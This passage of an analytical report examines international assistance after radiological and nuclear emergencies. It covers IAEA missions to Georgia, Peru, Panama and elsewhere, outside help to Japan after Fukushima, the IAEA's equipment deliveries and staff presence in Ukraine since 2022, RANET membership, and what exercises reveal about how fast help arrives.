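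The Georgians recovered both sources on 2 February, 29 days after the request. They did most of the work themselves, much as the Brazilians had in Goiânia. IAEA experts helped with the training, supplied dosimeters, checked the plan against international standards and dealt with foreign journalists. Two of the eight sources that had come with the generators were still missing when the IAEA published its report in 2014.

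In Honduras and Cambodia, the foreign teams did more of the work. In October 2010 a Mexican team recovered a caesium-137 source in San Pedro Sula, Honduras. Doctors place sources of this type inside or next to a tumour. In early 2012 Cambodia asked for help with an old treatment machine whose sources would not go back into their shielding. Australia sent a team and shipped a container, according to the IAEA's *News from the Incident and Emergency Centre* (2012). The team returned the sources to the safe position and, with Cambodia's agreement, took the machine out of use. Nobody had received too high a dose. The IAEA later grouped both cases under lost sources, although the sources in Cambodia were not missing.

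A slow mission can also be the right choice. Trinidad and Tobago wanted foreign doctors to examine cancer patients who had received too much radiation some years earlier. Preparations began in 2011, and an American team examined 30 patients in February 2012. A faster mission would have achieved little, and the extra time let the authorities choose which patients to have examined.

Transporting samples can also delay urgent help. After the Chilca accident, airlines wanted proof that the patients' blood, teeth and nail samples were not hazardous. Peru's nuclear institute and the IAEA prepared letters, and one of the French doctors took the samples to France. Latin America had its own network of laboratories for estimating radiation doses from blood, which had held an exercise in 2009 and 2010, but nobody activated it.

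### Georgia's requests before it joined the treaty

Georgia joined the Assistance Convention only in April 2018, and the treaty took effect there on 10 May, according to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets Georgia*. The IAEA nevertheless describes Georgia's 2002 request as one made under the Convention. Georgia was not yet a party when it asked for help after Lilo in 1997, twice after Lia, and again for the Lilo patient in 2016. As with Brazil in 1987, the IAEA could respond because Georgia was one of its member states.

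Georgia accepted the separate agreement on the IAEA's privileges and immunities even later, in October 2019. In September 2001 it had concluded a standard agreement on technical assistance from the agency. Under such agreements, the host country normally agrees to protect the IAEA's staff and experts, so the visitors to Lia may have had some legal protection. But these agreements are mainly for development projects, and it is unclear whether this one covered emergencies.

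In these four cases, better legal protection did not bring faster help. The first team set out a day after the request, despite the missing protections. French doctors went to Lima even though Peru had rejected the treaty's immunities and liability rules. Panama was a party, as the IAEA noted at the time, and had rejected neither set of rules outright, yet the team sent there took longer to arrive than the teams sent to Georgia and Chilca.

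France's own opt-outs probably leave French doctors without most of the treaty's detailed protection wherever they go, but they still went to Panama and twice to Peru. The written plans for the Peruvian missions may have given them some protection instead.

None of these accounts describes a lawsuit against a foreign helper, but this is weak evidence that helpers do not need protection. The IAEA states in its accident reports that they do not address legal responsibility, and a government that refused to send people because it feared a lawsuit would not appear in them. The teams were also small and mostly gave advice, while the riskiest treatment took place in hospitals abroad, where the treaty's liability rules do not apply.

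These accidents show only that several governments were willing to send a few doctors or physicists for about a week without the treaty's full protection. They leave open whether governments would accept the much greater legal risk of sending fifty people to work for months at a damaged reactor, or surgeons to operate in the requesting state.

Joining the treaty does not seem to have sped up the Lilo patient's treatment either. He entered Percy ten months after the treaty took effect in Georgia and seven months before Georgia accepted the agreement on the IAEA's immunities. The factsheet also shows that Georgia joined the companion treaty on early notification in 2010, almost eight years before the assistance treaty, although by then it had already had the IAEA's help after two accidents.

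### What the published cases leave out

The accidents with full reports are a small and unusual sample. In 2012 the IAEA learned of 219 events that involved or might have involved radiation, and it sent three field missions, to Peru, Cambodia, and Trinidad and Tobago. It later published a book on the Peruvian accident but covered the other two missions in a paragraph or two each in its newsletter. Reading only the books would suggest that missions mostly deal with severe burns.

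Countries that ask repeatedly are also overrepresented in the table. Peru and Georgia account for three of the four accidents, and both had dealt with the IAEA over an earlier accident, so their officials knew whom to call. A government asking for the first time might well take longer, as Panama did, although Peru also delayed after Ventanilla despite its experience.

Some patient transfers are hard to classify as requests under the Convention. Grégoire, Hadjidekova and colleagues (2013), in *Biological dosimetry assessments of a serious radiation accident in Bulgaria in 2011*, counted damaged chromosomes in five people exposed at a sterilisation plant in Stamboliyski, whom Bulgaria had sent to Paris for treatment. Laka, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy, puts the event at level 4 on the seven-level international scale in *Overexposure of workers at irradiation facility*. That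 is one level above Ventanilla. But a medical paper about chromosomes would not normally explain whether a government used the treaty or contacted Paris directly, so cases like this can easily be missed in a count of requests.

As with Goiânia, people who had helped in the response played a large part in writing the reports. The visiting experts wrote the Panama report, and French, Russian and Georgian specialists who had worked on the Lia case contributed to the Lia report. They knew the cases well, and their reports criticise the operators and sometimes the national authorities. The reports are less critical of the IAEA. The Chilca report calls the agency's response prompt and effective and recommends it as an example to other countries.

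The bias probably affects some of the delays more than others. Ministries and hospitals had little reason to invent a late diagnosis or a late request, so those dates are fairly reliable, though accidents that no doctor recognised are missing. The short time between request and arrival is more likely to understate the usual wait, because there might have been no mission to write about if no state had offered a team or a government had given up waiting. A country planning for an emergency should treat one to five days as a good result and plan for a longer wait.

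## Fukushima in 2011 and Ukraine since 2022

The accidents in Panama, Georgia and Peru each needed only a few foreign experts. The meltdown of three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011 and the war around Ukraine's nuclear plants since February 2022 have been far larger emergencies. Japan accepted a great deal of foreign help but did not request it under the Assistance Convention. Ukraine has sent the IAEA at least 23 requests, and the agency has used RANET to organise part of its response. But most of that help has been equipment shipments rather than the emergency teams the treaty's drafters had in mind.

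### Help for Japan outside the treaty

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami cut off the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant on Japan's Pacific coast. Cooling failed, the fuel in three reactors melted, and explosions wrecked several buildings over the next four days. Japan had been a party to the Assistance Convention since 1987 and could have asked any other party or the IAEA for help under it. It did not, and nobody used RANET, as the IAEA acknowledged in the 2013 edition of its manual and again in 2018.

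Foreign help arrived anyway, most of it from the United States, which has large military bases in Japan. A US Department of Energy team landed with radiation detectors on 16 March and began surveying from the air the next day. The US nuclear regulator sent reactor specialists to Tokyo. The US Navy lent barges of fresh water to replace the seawater that the plant's operator, TEPCO, was pumping into the reactors, because salt can corrode and clog a cooling system.

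France sent a rescue team that included radiation specialists, and French nuclear companies shipped boric acid, masks and protective suits. South Korea also sent boric acid. Some of the most useful equipment came through ordinary commerce, including a German-made concrete pump with a long arm that could pour water into a spent fuel pool from above.

The IAEA offered its good offices on the day of the earthquake, and Japan agreed to receive its experts. The first monitoring team arrived on 18 March with Yukiya Amano, then the agency's Director General, and more teams followed over the next month. On 30 March the IAEA announced that contamination of the soil in Iitate, a village about 40 kilometres northwest of the plant, exceeded one of its criteria for evacuation. In April Japan told the villagers to leave. Japanese measurements supported the same conclusion, so the IAEA does not deserve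 all the credit for the evacuation, but it publicly reported a problem that the government had been slow to act on.

Japan therefore received help through a military alliance, direct offers from governments, commercial contracts and IAEA missions outside the Assistance Convention. A count of how often countries have invoked the Convention would include none of this help.

### What slowed the help

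More than 160 countries and regions offered Japan help with the earthquake, the tsunami and the reactors, which was more than it could easily handle. An official had to read each offer, and people who knew the plant had to judge whether anything meant for the reactors would fit, while they were busy trying to cool the fuel.

The Americans also struggled at first to find out what was happening at the plant and which ministry could accept their help. On 22 March, eleven days after the tsunami, the two governments began daily meetings of the Japanese ministries, TEPCO and the American agencies. Under RANET, an assistance officer and a joint command do roughly the same job as these meetings. Although Japan and the United States had been allies for half a century, they had to create this arrangement during the accident.

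The first American flights to map radiation showed a strip of heavy contamination running northwest from the plant, well beyond the 20-kilometre evacuation zone. The United States gave Japan the results within days. Japan's nuclear safety agency and science ministry both had them, but neither passed them to the prime minister's office, which was deciding whom to evacuate. Some residents had fled in the direction the contamination took. A request under the treaty would not have prevented the failure to pass on the results, because it happened after the help had arrived.

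Governments that sent help also had to protect their own people. The United States advised its citizens to stay 80 kilometres from the plant, four times the radius of the Japanese evacuation zone, and kept its forces outside that distance unless they had special permission. Japanese vessels towed the water barges for the last part of the journey. Any government that lends people for a reactor accident will probably set similar limits, so the requesting state needs its own staff for the most dangerous work.

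### Why Japan did not invoke the treaty

Neither edition of the IAEA manual gives Japan's reasons, so the usual explanations are inferences, and some fit the facts better than others.

Japan had 54 reactors, a large nuclear industry and hospitals that could treat radiation injuries, so it did not need a team like the one that went to Lima. But it still accepted foreign aircraft, water barges and boric acid, which a country that could manage alone would have declined.

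The alliance with the United States better explains why Japan did not invoke the Assistance Convention. American forces were already in the country, the two governments had liaison officers, and a 1960 agreement set the legal status of American troops. Because that agreement already covered their help, Japan would have gained little from the convention's default terms on immunities. But Japan could have mentioned the convention in a request to Washington without changing anything else. The alliance may explain why nobody saw a reason to invoke the convention, but it does not show that anyone considered doing so and decided against it.

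RANET's limited coverage of reactor emergencies could also explain why Japan did not use the network for the damaged reactors, but not why it did not use it for the surrounding countryside. The IAEA wrote in 2013 that, up to and including the 2010 edition of the manual, RANET had concentrated on the consequences of an emergency and had not focused on assessing and managing one inside a nuclear installation. A Japanese official looking for advice on cooling a melted core would have found little in the register. However, RANET already covered radiation surveys, sampling and dose estimates, and Japan accepted this kind of help from the United States and the IAEA.

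The difficulty of matching offers to needs was real, but it is the weakest explanation because it was a reason to ask the IAEA to coordinate. The treaty requires the agency to do so if the requesting state wants it. Still, a ministry under great pressure might have seen the IAEA as one more office to keep informed.

### The 2011 Action Plan and the new functional area

The IAEA's General Conference endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety in September 2011, six months after the accident. In January 2012 the agency held a meeting on how to extend RANET under the plan. Participants concluded that there was a need to "fully utilize" the network, which suggests that it had not been fully used in 2011. They also proposed that states should be able to register experts who could advise on bringing a damaged plant under control.

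The 2013 RANET manual added nuclear installation assessment and advice as a functional area. The change took effect on 1 September 2013, almost two and a half years after the Fukushima accident. The manual also described the RANET database on the IAEA's secure emergency website and gave mission leaders task lists.

The Action Plan also gave the IAEA's secretariat the task of providing governments and the public with clear information during an emergency about its possible consequences, including a prognosis. In 2011 the agency had mostly passed on what Japan reported, which was of limited use to a foreign embassy deciding whether to fly its citizens home. The secretariat concluded that RANET could help with this task, so the network can be useful in a large accident even if the affected state never asks for a team.

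The IAEA widened the network again in the 2018 edition, after a large exercise in 2013 and a survey of members in 2016. It added radiation mapping to the network's capabilities and made clear that RANET covers an emergency "regardless of its origin", including a deliberate one. It also included a sample request and a sample offer, which might have saved the Japanese government some time in 2011.

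These changes fill the gap the IAEA had identified, but they probably would not have saved the reactors at Fukushima. The fuel in the first reactor melted within about a day of the tsunami, and the fuel in the other two within four days. Even the quickest missions to Georgia and Peru took a day or two to arrive after the request, and those teams did not need to know the design of a particular plant. Experts advising from home could help sooner if the operator has a working telephone line and someone free to answer it.

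### Ukraine's list

When Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, Ukraine had 15 reactors at four nuclear power plants. Russian troops occupied the Chernobyl site for five weeks. They also seized the Zaporizhzhya plant, the country's largest, and still hold it.

On 22 April 2022, Ukraine used the IAEA's secure emergency website to send a detailed list of the equipment it needed, according to PIR Center's *IAEA Assistance For The Safe Operation Of Ukrainian NPPS* (2022). Ukraine addressed the request to the IAEA and 31 of its member states. The list included radiation monitors, protective clothing, computer support, power supplies and diesel generators. The IAEA said it would coordinate the response through RANET, and that many states had already said they were ready to help.

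Some equipment had arrived before the list. Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, brought a first batch to the South Ukraine plant in March. In late April an IAEA team took personal radiation detectors, spectrometers and protective clothing to Chernobyl. A few people could carry these items, and the agency did not need a donor state to release them.

By early June the IAEA had added the offers it had received to Ukraine's longer list, to set priorities and avoid duplicates, according to Interfax (2022). Grossi still hoped that more RANET members would offer help.

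The first shipment through RANET reached Ukraine in July, roughly three months after the request. In the IAEA's *Update 86* (2022), Grossi mentioned "significant logistical and other hurdles" but did not describe them. The shipment contained more than 160 dosimeters and monitors, along with hundreds of masks, suits, gloves and other protective items. Australia donated its share, and the IAEA bought the rest with French money.

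Equipment took three months to reach Ukraine, far longer than the one to five days that teams took to reach Georgia, Panama and Peru, but delivering it was a harder task. Those teams could take commercial flights, whereas the IAEA had to collect offers, order goods and move them overland into a country at war whose airspace was closed to civilian flights. Ukraine also had working plants and trained staff, and a delay of weeks for most of the requested items did not put anyone in immediate danger. The delay would have been much more serious if the generators had been needed immediately to keep a reactor cool.

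The exact number of states that responded in the first year is also unclear. In July 2022 the IAEA counted 12 RANET members that had offered specialised equipment, including France. Its annual report for 2022 listed 11 states that had offered equipment, and 12 states and one international organisation that had offered cash. The difference may simply be that France gave money for equipment and was later counted as a cash donor.

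### What has arrived

The fullest accounts are Grossi's reports to the IAEA's Board of Governors. By 29 August 2025, the IAEA had organised 152 deliveries worth about €19.2 million, according to its *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025).

| Programme | Requests | Deliveries | Value delivered | Bought and awaiting delivery | Still in procurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety and security equipment | 18 | 104 | €16.9 million | Over €4.5 million | Over €1.6 million |
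| Medical care for plant staff | 7 | 44 | €2.1 million | Over €0.5 million | About €1.7 million |
| Kherson region after the dam's destruction | 3 | 4 | About €0.2 million | Over €0.2 million | Over €1.9 million |

The agency counted 23 official requests in all, but the counts for the three programmes add up to 28, probably because some requests covered more than one programme.

The average delivery was worth about €126,000. Many deliveries were of everyday equipment that a plant or hospital needs to keep running, such as a battery charger for the Khmelnytskyy plant or an ultrasound machine for the medical unit at Rivne. Others were more specialised, such as a truck for moving radioactive material. The IAEA helped to design the truck, and the European Union and Sweden paid for it.

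IAEA deliveries of equipment to Ukraine have become faster. Ukrinform's *IAEA provides Ukraine with 5M euros worth of equipment* gives their total value as €5 million, apparently in the first half of 2023, and its *IAEA provided Ukraine with EUR 8.5M worth of equipment since war started* gives more than €8.5 million, apparently by early 2024. Global Issues' *Nuclear energy watchdog chief raises 'serious' safety concerns over sites in Ukraine* (2025) gives €15.6 million in March 2025. Its wording links this sum to 31 shipments since November 2024, but the sum fits the other figures only if it covers the whole war.

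The IAEA had made 188 deliveries by around December 2025, according to its statement on ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information service. In late April 2026 Grossi put the value at €25 million in equipment and €3 million in medical supplies, according to New Kerala's *IAEA and Ukraine Sign Energy Reconstruction Deal on Chornobyl Anniversary*. It is unclear whether the larger figure includes the smaller, so the total was between €25 million and €28 million. Either way, the IAEA delivered more in those eight months than it had by the time it reported its first €5 million.

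The help for the Kherson region shows how long the early stages can take. The Kakhovka dam collapsed in June 2023, and that month the IAEA announced a programme to help with the flood's effects on water, food and health. By the end of May 2025 it had made one delivery. It made three more that summer and had made more than 20 in total by April 2026, according to the IAEA's *Update 348* (2026). The deliveries included laboratory equipment for detecting diseases, which is still of some use three years after the flood but would have been much more useful in the first summer.

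### Donated goods and donated money

By August 2025, 30 states had offered cash or equipment. Of these, 26 had offered cash and 13 had offered equipment, with nine offering both. The European Union had also offered cash. Most of the states were European countries or close partners of the United States. China and Saudi Arabia had offered cash as well, but Russia is not listed as offering either cash or equipment.

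Donated money seems to have worked better than donated equipment. All eight deliveries of safety and security equipment in the summer of 2025 consisted of items the IAEA had bought with donors' money, and no state made a new offer of equipment. More than three years after Ukraine sent its list, the agency was still working with Canada and Ukraine on the assistance action plan for Canada's third and last shipment. It had also just resumed talks with Japan about a donation.

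Donating money has practical advantages over donating equipment. A donated generator has to match the plant's voltage and fuel, someone has to maintain it, and all the governments involved have to agree on the terms. With money, the IAEA can buy what the plant asked for. But buying takes time too, so a shortage of donors cannot have been the only cause of delay. At the end of August 2025, goods worth over €10 million were still being procured or awaiting delivery, more than half the value of everything the agency had delivered by then.

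Some states have paid for a specific need. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine to receive vital spare parts for nuclear plants following IAEA-facilitated deal* describes an agreement between the IAEA, France and Energoatom, which runs Ukraine's nuclear plants, on spare parts for the emergency diesel generators at the South Ukraine plant. Even a small part can matter a great deal because the generators keep the cooling pumps running when the grid fails.

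Ukraine has not had to pay for any of the help whose donors the IAEA names. The treaty's rules on reimbursement therefore remain untested, as they did with the patients from Chilca and Ventanilla. Because the donors' money is in addition to the IAEA's regular budget, the programme is also partly protected from the agency's cash shortage, although the staff who run it may not be.

### Is this help under the treaty?

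The legal basis is less clear than for Peru or Panama. The IAEA told its Board that it provides the safety and security equipment under its statutory functions and the "operational arrangements" of the Assistance Convention, which include RANET. Its statutory functions allow it to act as a go-between when one member state supplies goods or services to another, whether or not there is an emergency.

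The IAEA's web page *Assistance to Ukraine* describes rapid deployment under the Convention as a separate part of the programme. After an accident, a team would assess the damage and help on site. No emergency in Ukraine had required such a team when the agency wrote the page, apparently in 2024.

Not all 23 requests should be counted as invocations of the treaty. It was written for accidents that have already begun, while the agency has used its network, website and sample documents to prevent one. The treaty does not prohibit this, and a diesel generator is surely better used to prevent an accident than to respond to one.

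### People on site during a war

The IAEA has kept staff at the Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant since September 2022, and at Ukraine's three other nuclear power plants and Chernobyl since January 2023. They inspect the sites, talk to the operators and report what they see. By the end of August 2025 the agency had sent 217 missions with 176 staff members, who had spent a combined 474 months in the country. Half had gone at least twice, and some more than 12 times.

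A mission like the one to Lima needs one good team for about a week, but a presence that lasts for years needs replacements every few weeks, and the same small group keeps going back. The IAEA has staffed such a presence with its own employees, while states have sent money and goods. Using agency staff avoids some of the problems with immunity, because they have their own agreement on privileges, but it is still unclear whether governments would lend their experts for such work.

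The staff work in considerable danger. They regularly hear explosions and gunfire at Zaporizhzhya, and air raid alarms at all the sites have sometimes sent them to shelters. In the summer of 2025, fighting delayed the change of teams at Zaporizhzhya. In April 2026, a drone attack killed someone at a transport workshop a few kilometres from the plant. By September, IAEA staff were attending mine clearance, according to EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 7* (2026).

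The RANET manual bars teams from working in unsafe conditions. A strict reading of that rule might have kept everyone away from Zaporizhzhya, where outside observers are most needed. The IAEA has instead accepted some risk and tried to reduce it by negotiating safe passage. A national regulator lending three of its inspectors might well not accept the same risk.

### The occupied plant

The treaty puts the requesting state in overall charge of assistance on its territory. At Zaporizhzhya that state is Ukraine, since the IAEA's Board does not recognise Russia's claim to own the plant, but Russian forces control the entrance. The IAEA has complained repeatedly that they restrict its access and the information it receives, and the European Union made the same complaint in September 2026.

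Grossi therefore has to deal with both governments. In June 2025 he met President Volodymyr Zelenskyy in Kyiv and, three days later, the head of Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, in Kaliningrad. In Kaliningrad they discussed, among other things, how to rotate the teams safely. The treaty has no procedure for this because its drafters assumed that the government asking for help would control the place where the helpers worked.

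The Zaporizhzhya plant, which faces the greatest risk, has received observers and diplomacy, but most of the equipment has gone elsewhere. The IAEA lists medical facilities at the other three power plants and Chernobyl as beneficiaries of its medical programme, but not Zaporizhzhya. The plant itself was also not among the recipients the IAEA named for the summer of 2025.

The diplomacy has been important because the greatest threat is the loss of electricity. All six reactors are shut down, but their fuel still needs cooling. The plant lost all outside power nine times in the roughly 40 months to July 2025, and another 17 times in the 14 months to September 2026. From 20 August to 7 September it ran on its emergency generators, and the fighting made it harder to deliver fuel for them.

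The main power line's damaged cables hang above the Dnipro river, where no crew can work unless both armies stop shooting. Repairs therefore depended on local ceasefires, which no foreign team or register of equipment could have replaced. Grossi had negotiated seven by September 2026, and the seventh allowed Ukrainian workers to repair the backup line. In late November the IAEA was negotiating a ninth, while the plant relied on its generators for the 28th time.

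### Donors who take sides

Most of the donors to Ukraine have an opinion about who is to blame, which is rare among those who help after an accident with a radioactive source. At the Board meeting in September 2026, the European Union called on Russia to withdraw from the whole of Ukraine and hand back the plant. Denmark, another donor, agreed and blamed Russia's invasion for every nuclear danger it had described, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Nuclear safety, security and safeguards in Ukraine* (2026).

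These governments also pay for much of the IAEA's work in Ukraine, including the presence of its staff. Russia could argue that observers funded by these governments are not neutral. The donors could reply that the law is on their side and that they should not have to stay silent about an invasion to fund radiation monitoring. The IAEA has not said that its funding is the reason for the limits on its access, and an occupying army has other reasons to keep inspectors away from its equipment.

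Ukraine also doubts the agency's neutrality. On 17 November 2026 its foreign ministry protested against Grossi's plan to appoint Alexey Ferapontov, deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator, as one of his deputies (Basmat, 2026, *Ukraine protests IAEA chief's plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official as deputy*). Ukraine had sanctioned Ferapontov in 2023 for helping to extend Russian regulatory control over Zaporizhzhya. Grossi made the appointment within days, and it takes effect in 2027.

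Ferapontov will run the department for nuclear energy. The Incident and Emergency Centre belongs to a different department, so he probably won't handle Ukraine's requests. Still, a state that requests help has to tell the agency about its weak points, such as which generators are short of parts. If Ukraine trusts the agency less, it may share less, and the help will fit its needs less well. This problem may have no fully satisfactory solution, because the agency has to negotiate with both sides and can't easily exclude the nationals of one of them.

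### How far two cases can take the argument

In a large emergency, a state may find it harder to use help than to get it. Japan had offers from most of the world and a capable ally nearby, yet officials failed to use one of the best radiation maps available to them. Ukraine had willing donors, but the IAEA was still waiting for millions of euros' worth of goods it had ordered. A government preparing for an emergency should therefore decide who will read the offers, who will know what the plant needs and who will pass foreign radiation measurements to the people ordering an evacuation.

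Despite Fukushima, the treaty may still be useful for reactor accidents, because few states that run a nuclear plant have Japan's industry and an ally's aircraft already stationed in the country. A state with one or two reactors and no such ally might ask the IAEA for help on the first day. Nobody knows how many RANET members would send people, especially if the wind were carrying radioactive material towards their own countries.

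Ukraine is just as unusual a case. The deliveries there show that the IAEA can collect money and equipment for years and get them to the right plant. They are weak evidence of how well it would respond to a sudden release of radioactive material, when help that took three months to arrive would be useless. The war also makes it impossible to tell how much of the delay RANET's procedures caused.

Like the smaller accidents, Fukushima and Ukraine do not show whether governments would send large teams without the treaty's full legal protection. The Americans in Japan had their own agreement, and the IAEA sent its own staff to Ukraine.

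## How often missions are sent and what exercises show about speed

Apart from its work in Ukraine, the IAEA typically sends only one or two assistance missions a year. Exercises are far more common. In a March 2019 exercise, 17 states made mock requests for help within three days, more than the number of real missions the IAEA had between 2010 and 2019. But exercises show much less about speed than their number suggests.

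### Yearly counts

*Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response*, a chapter of the IAEA's annual report for 2019, includes a chart of the Incident and Emergency Centre's work since 2005. The table adds the figures for 2020 from the next annual report.

| Year | Recorded events | Events with a response by the centre | Offers of good offices | Assistance missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 170 | 22 | 9 | 1 |
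| 2006 | 168 | 29 | 9 | 1 |
| 2007 | 140 | 24 | 5 | 1 |
| 2008 | 183 | 43 | 5 | 2 |
| 2009 | 211 | 22 | 4 | 1 |
| 2010 | 148 | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| 2011 | 105 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 2012 | 219 | 34 | 17 | 3 |
| 2013 | 219 | 51 | 18 | 2 |
| 2014 | 240 | 39 | 17 | 2 |
| 2015 | 264 | 29 | 6 | 0 |
| 2016 | 234 | 31 | 9 | 1 |
| 2017 | 206 | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| 2018 | 313 | 60 | 5 | 1 |
| 2019 | 245 | 56 | 4 | 3 |
| 2020 | 177 | 54 | 1 | 1 |
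| **Total** | **3,242** | **540** | **125** | **23** |

A recorded event is one that involved or may have involved radiation. The IAEA may learn of it from a government, an earthquake alert or a news report. The annual reports for 2012 and 2018 give the same yearly figures, and the IAEA fact sheet *IEC Incident and Emergency Centre* (2020) gives the same totals for events and responses up to 2019. In 2012 the IAEA labelled the last column "field team deployment" instead of "assistance missions", but the numbers are the same.

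The average is 1.4 missions a year, or one for every 141 recorded events and one for every 23 events with a response. If missions were spread evenly across the roughly 120 parties to the Assistance Convention, each party would receive one about every 80 years. But a few countries, such as Peru and Georgia, have asked for help several times, and most have probably never received a mission.

The numbers are too small to show a trend. There were six missions in the first five years, 11 in the next five and five from 2015 to 2019, although the number of recorded events kept rising. If missions occurred at random at the average rate of 1.4 a year, nearly four of the 16 years would have none on average, but only two did.

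Counting also gives every event the same weight. The year of the Fukushima accident, 2011, has the fewest recorded events and responses in the table and only one mission, which makes it look like the centre's least busy year. The IAEA sent several teams to Japan that year, so it must have either grouped them together or left most of them out.

In 2021 Thailand asked for help, and the IAEA coordinated its first virtual assistance mission, using capabilities that states had registered in RANET. If a mission whose experts stay at home counts, the total is now at least 24, though the label used in 2012 would not have covered such a mission.

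Mission counts since 2022 are hard to compare with earlier ones because the IAEA calls each rotation of its staff in Ukraine a mission, and by August 2025 it had sent 217. Including them would raise the yearly figure from one or two to more than 60, even though no accident had required an emergency team. A useful count for these years would have to list the Ukraine missions separately.

### Why missions are not the same as requests

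After the Chilca accident, Peru made two requests in 2012, one for a medical team and one for a hospital place abroad. The IAEA counted one mission to Peru that year and described the treatment in Paris as additional to it. Trinidad and Tobago's mission is listed under 2012, although preparations for it began in 2011. Thailand's requests in 2021 led to a single virtual mission.

The last column of the table omits requests that did not lead to a mission. A government may get the advice it needs by telephone, find another helper, or withdraw its request because no state has the right team. The 540 events with a response may include these cases, but they also include events in which nobody asked for help. The number of missions is therefore probably a rough minimum for the number of requests that went through the IAEA.

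Offers of good offices are also a poor measure of demand. They rose from six in 2011 to 17 in 2012 and stayed near that level for two more years. In 2012, 11 of the 17 offers followed earthquakes or tsunamis, which may not have damaged any radiation source. None of that year's three missions followed an earthquake or tsunami. The difference between 125 offers and 23 missions therefore does not mean that about a hundred governments refused help they needed.

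Most of the missions whose purpose is known were medical. Peru in 2012 and 2014, Trinidad and Tobago in 2012, and Georgia in 2016 asked for doctors to assess people who had received too much radiation. South Africa asked for the same help after a patient was overexposed, according to the IAEA's annual report for 2018. Honduras and Cambodia needed help with radioactive sources.

Lebanon's request in 2020, by contrast, was for independent experts to confirm its own findings. After a huge explosion in Beirut on 4 August, the authorities had surveyed the site, collected samples of food, seawater, soil and building material, and found nothing unusual. Four experts from Denmark and France and four IAEA staff came more than a month after the explosion. They measured only natural background radiation, and laboratories in France and Switzerland found no elevated levels in the samples.

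The team also checked sources at two hospitals near the explosion, visited scrapyards and trained local staff to use hand-held detectors, which it left behind. Lebanon's own measurements had been right, so the mission's main benefit was to reassure the public. The head of Lebanon's atomic energy commission called it an important step in doing so. A state may therefore ask for help with a task it can do itself if its people are more likely to believe foreign experts.

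The IAEA pointed out that even a month after the explosion, the team would have detected any later rise in radiation. That is a fair defence for a mission of this kind, but people who had breathed the dust would have wanted an answer in August. The pandemic had also made travel difficult. The agency's account does not show how much of the month was spent waiting for a formal request, finding experts or arranging the journey.

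### How many states have registered

RANET had 22 members at the end of 2012 and 30 when Denmark joined in 2016. By the end of that year it had 31, or 27% of the 113 parties to the Assistance Convention, according to the IAEA. Ukraine also joined that year and later became the largest recipient of help through the network.

Membership of the Response and Assistance Network reached 34 by March 2019 and 35 in 2020, when India joined. The United Arab Emirates became the 43rd member in March 2024, Gulf Today reported. The network still had 43 members at the end of that year, when the treaty had 129 parties, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025). One third of the parties had therefore registered some assistance capability.

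The treaty requires parties to identify what they could lend only "within the limits of their capabilities", so a state with two hospital physicists and one detector may have nothing to register. But some parties with large hospitals and laboratories are also missing from the register. Some of them may be willing to help without registering, as Chile did when its surgeons treated the worker from Chilca.

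Countries also differ widely in what they offer, which a count of countries doesn't show. The United Arab Emirates registered capabilities in five of the eight functional areas, including two hospitals and the company that operates its nuclear power plant. A state that registered a single laboratory would count the same. Because the register is on the IAEA's secure website, outsiders can't calculate how many of the 43 countries could treat a severe burn or recover a radioactive source, or tell which capability is scarcest.

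Of the 30 members that the IAEA listed in 2016, 16 were in Europe (not counting Turkey), two were in Latin America and two were in Africa (Egypt and Nigeria). Distance matters more for vehicles, lead containers and aircraft with detectors than for patients, who can fly from Africa to Paris, or blood samples, which can be sent to a laboratory by air.

Missions did not become more frequent as the network gained members. The IAEA carried out seven from 2012 to 2014 and six from 2015 to 2020. If a shortage of registered teams had been the main limit, missions should have become more frequent. The number of requests is more likely to be the limit, though there could still be shortages in particular specialities, such as treating radiation burns.

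### What each exercise can measure

The IAEA calls its exercises under the two 1986 treaties Convention Exercises, or ConvEx. The simplest ones check whether someone answers an alert. In ConvEx-2b, participants practise requesting and offering help. ConvEx-3, the largest, simulates a severe emergency and is held every three to five years.

| Exercise | What participants did | What it can measure | What it leaves out |
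|---|---|---|---|
| Communication tests, 2023 and 2024 | Contact points confirmed a test message | Whether the alert gets a reply | Whether the state can help |
| Assistance exercises, March 2019 and March 2020 | Officials exchanged simulated requests, offers and plans | Whether offices know the procedure | Payment, travel and the release of a real team |
| Las Vegas, September 2019 | A team from five countries and the IAEA searched for hidden sources | How well foreign experts work together | The time needed to assemble and travel |
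| Forsmark, October 2019 | Sweden requested help during a 36-hour exercise, and a team came the following week | The steps from a request to field work | An unexpected request |
| Romania, October 2023 and June 2025 | Foreign teams measured radiation from the air and by road | Whether teams can work and share data in the field | An unexpected request |

The March 2019 assistance exercise is the clearest test of offers of help. According to Harvey's *IAEA holds exercise to test international capabilities for assistance*, 39 states and three international organisations took part. Seventeen states each received a different emergency scenario and asked for help. The other 22 states and the three organisations responded with plans that included radiation surveys, detection equipment, helicopters and medical support. Fifteen IAEA staff worked on the exercise over three days and nights.

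The 17 states that asked for help and the 22 that offered it add up to all 39, so it seems that every state that was not asking for help offered it. The figure of 22 is therefore probably the number of states that practised offering, and it does not show what share of states would answer a real request. Harvey does not report how long the offers took.

A year later the IAEA repeated the exercise while many of its staff and participants were working from home because of the pandemic. *EPR Insights* (2020), an IAEA newsletter, lists 17 requesting and 18 assisting states, along with two weather centres that forecast how radioactive material would spread. The plans included coronavirus tests on arrival and protective equipment for the visiting teams. This was useful practice, since a real team went to Beirut less than six months later.

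RANET had 35 members at the time, and states outside the network could also take part, so at most about half of the members practised giving help. The assistance exercises have since become more frequent, and in 2024 the IAEA held three, in which 35, 22 and 35 states took part.

The IAEA said that the 2020 exercise tested how efficiently states request and offer help, and that it would publish the results on its secure website, which governments can read but the public can't. The agency could make public the typical time from a request to the first offer, and from the offer to a signed plan, without naming any state, so that governments could see which step to prepare for.

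In June 2012 the IAEA introduced the first manual with expected times for governments and the agency to notify each other of an emergency and exchange information. The rules for sending a RANET team, a more complex task, still include no such times.

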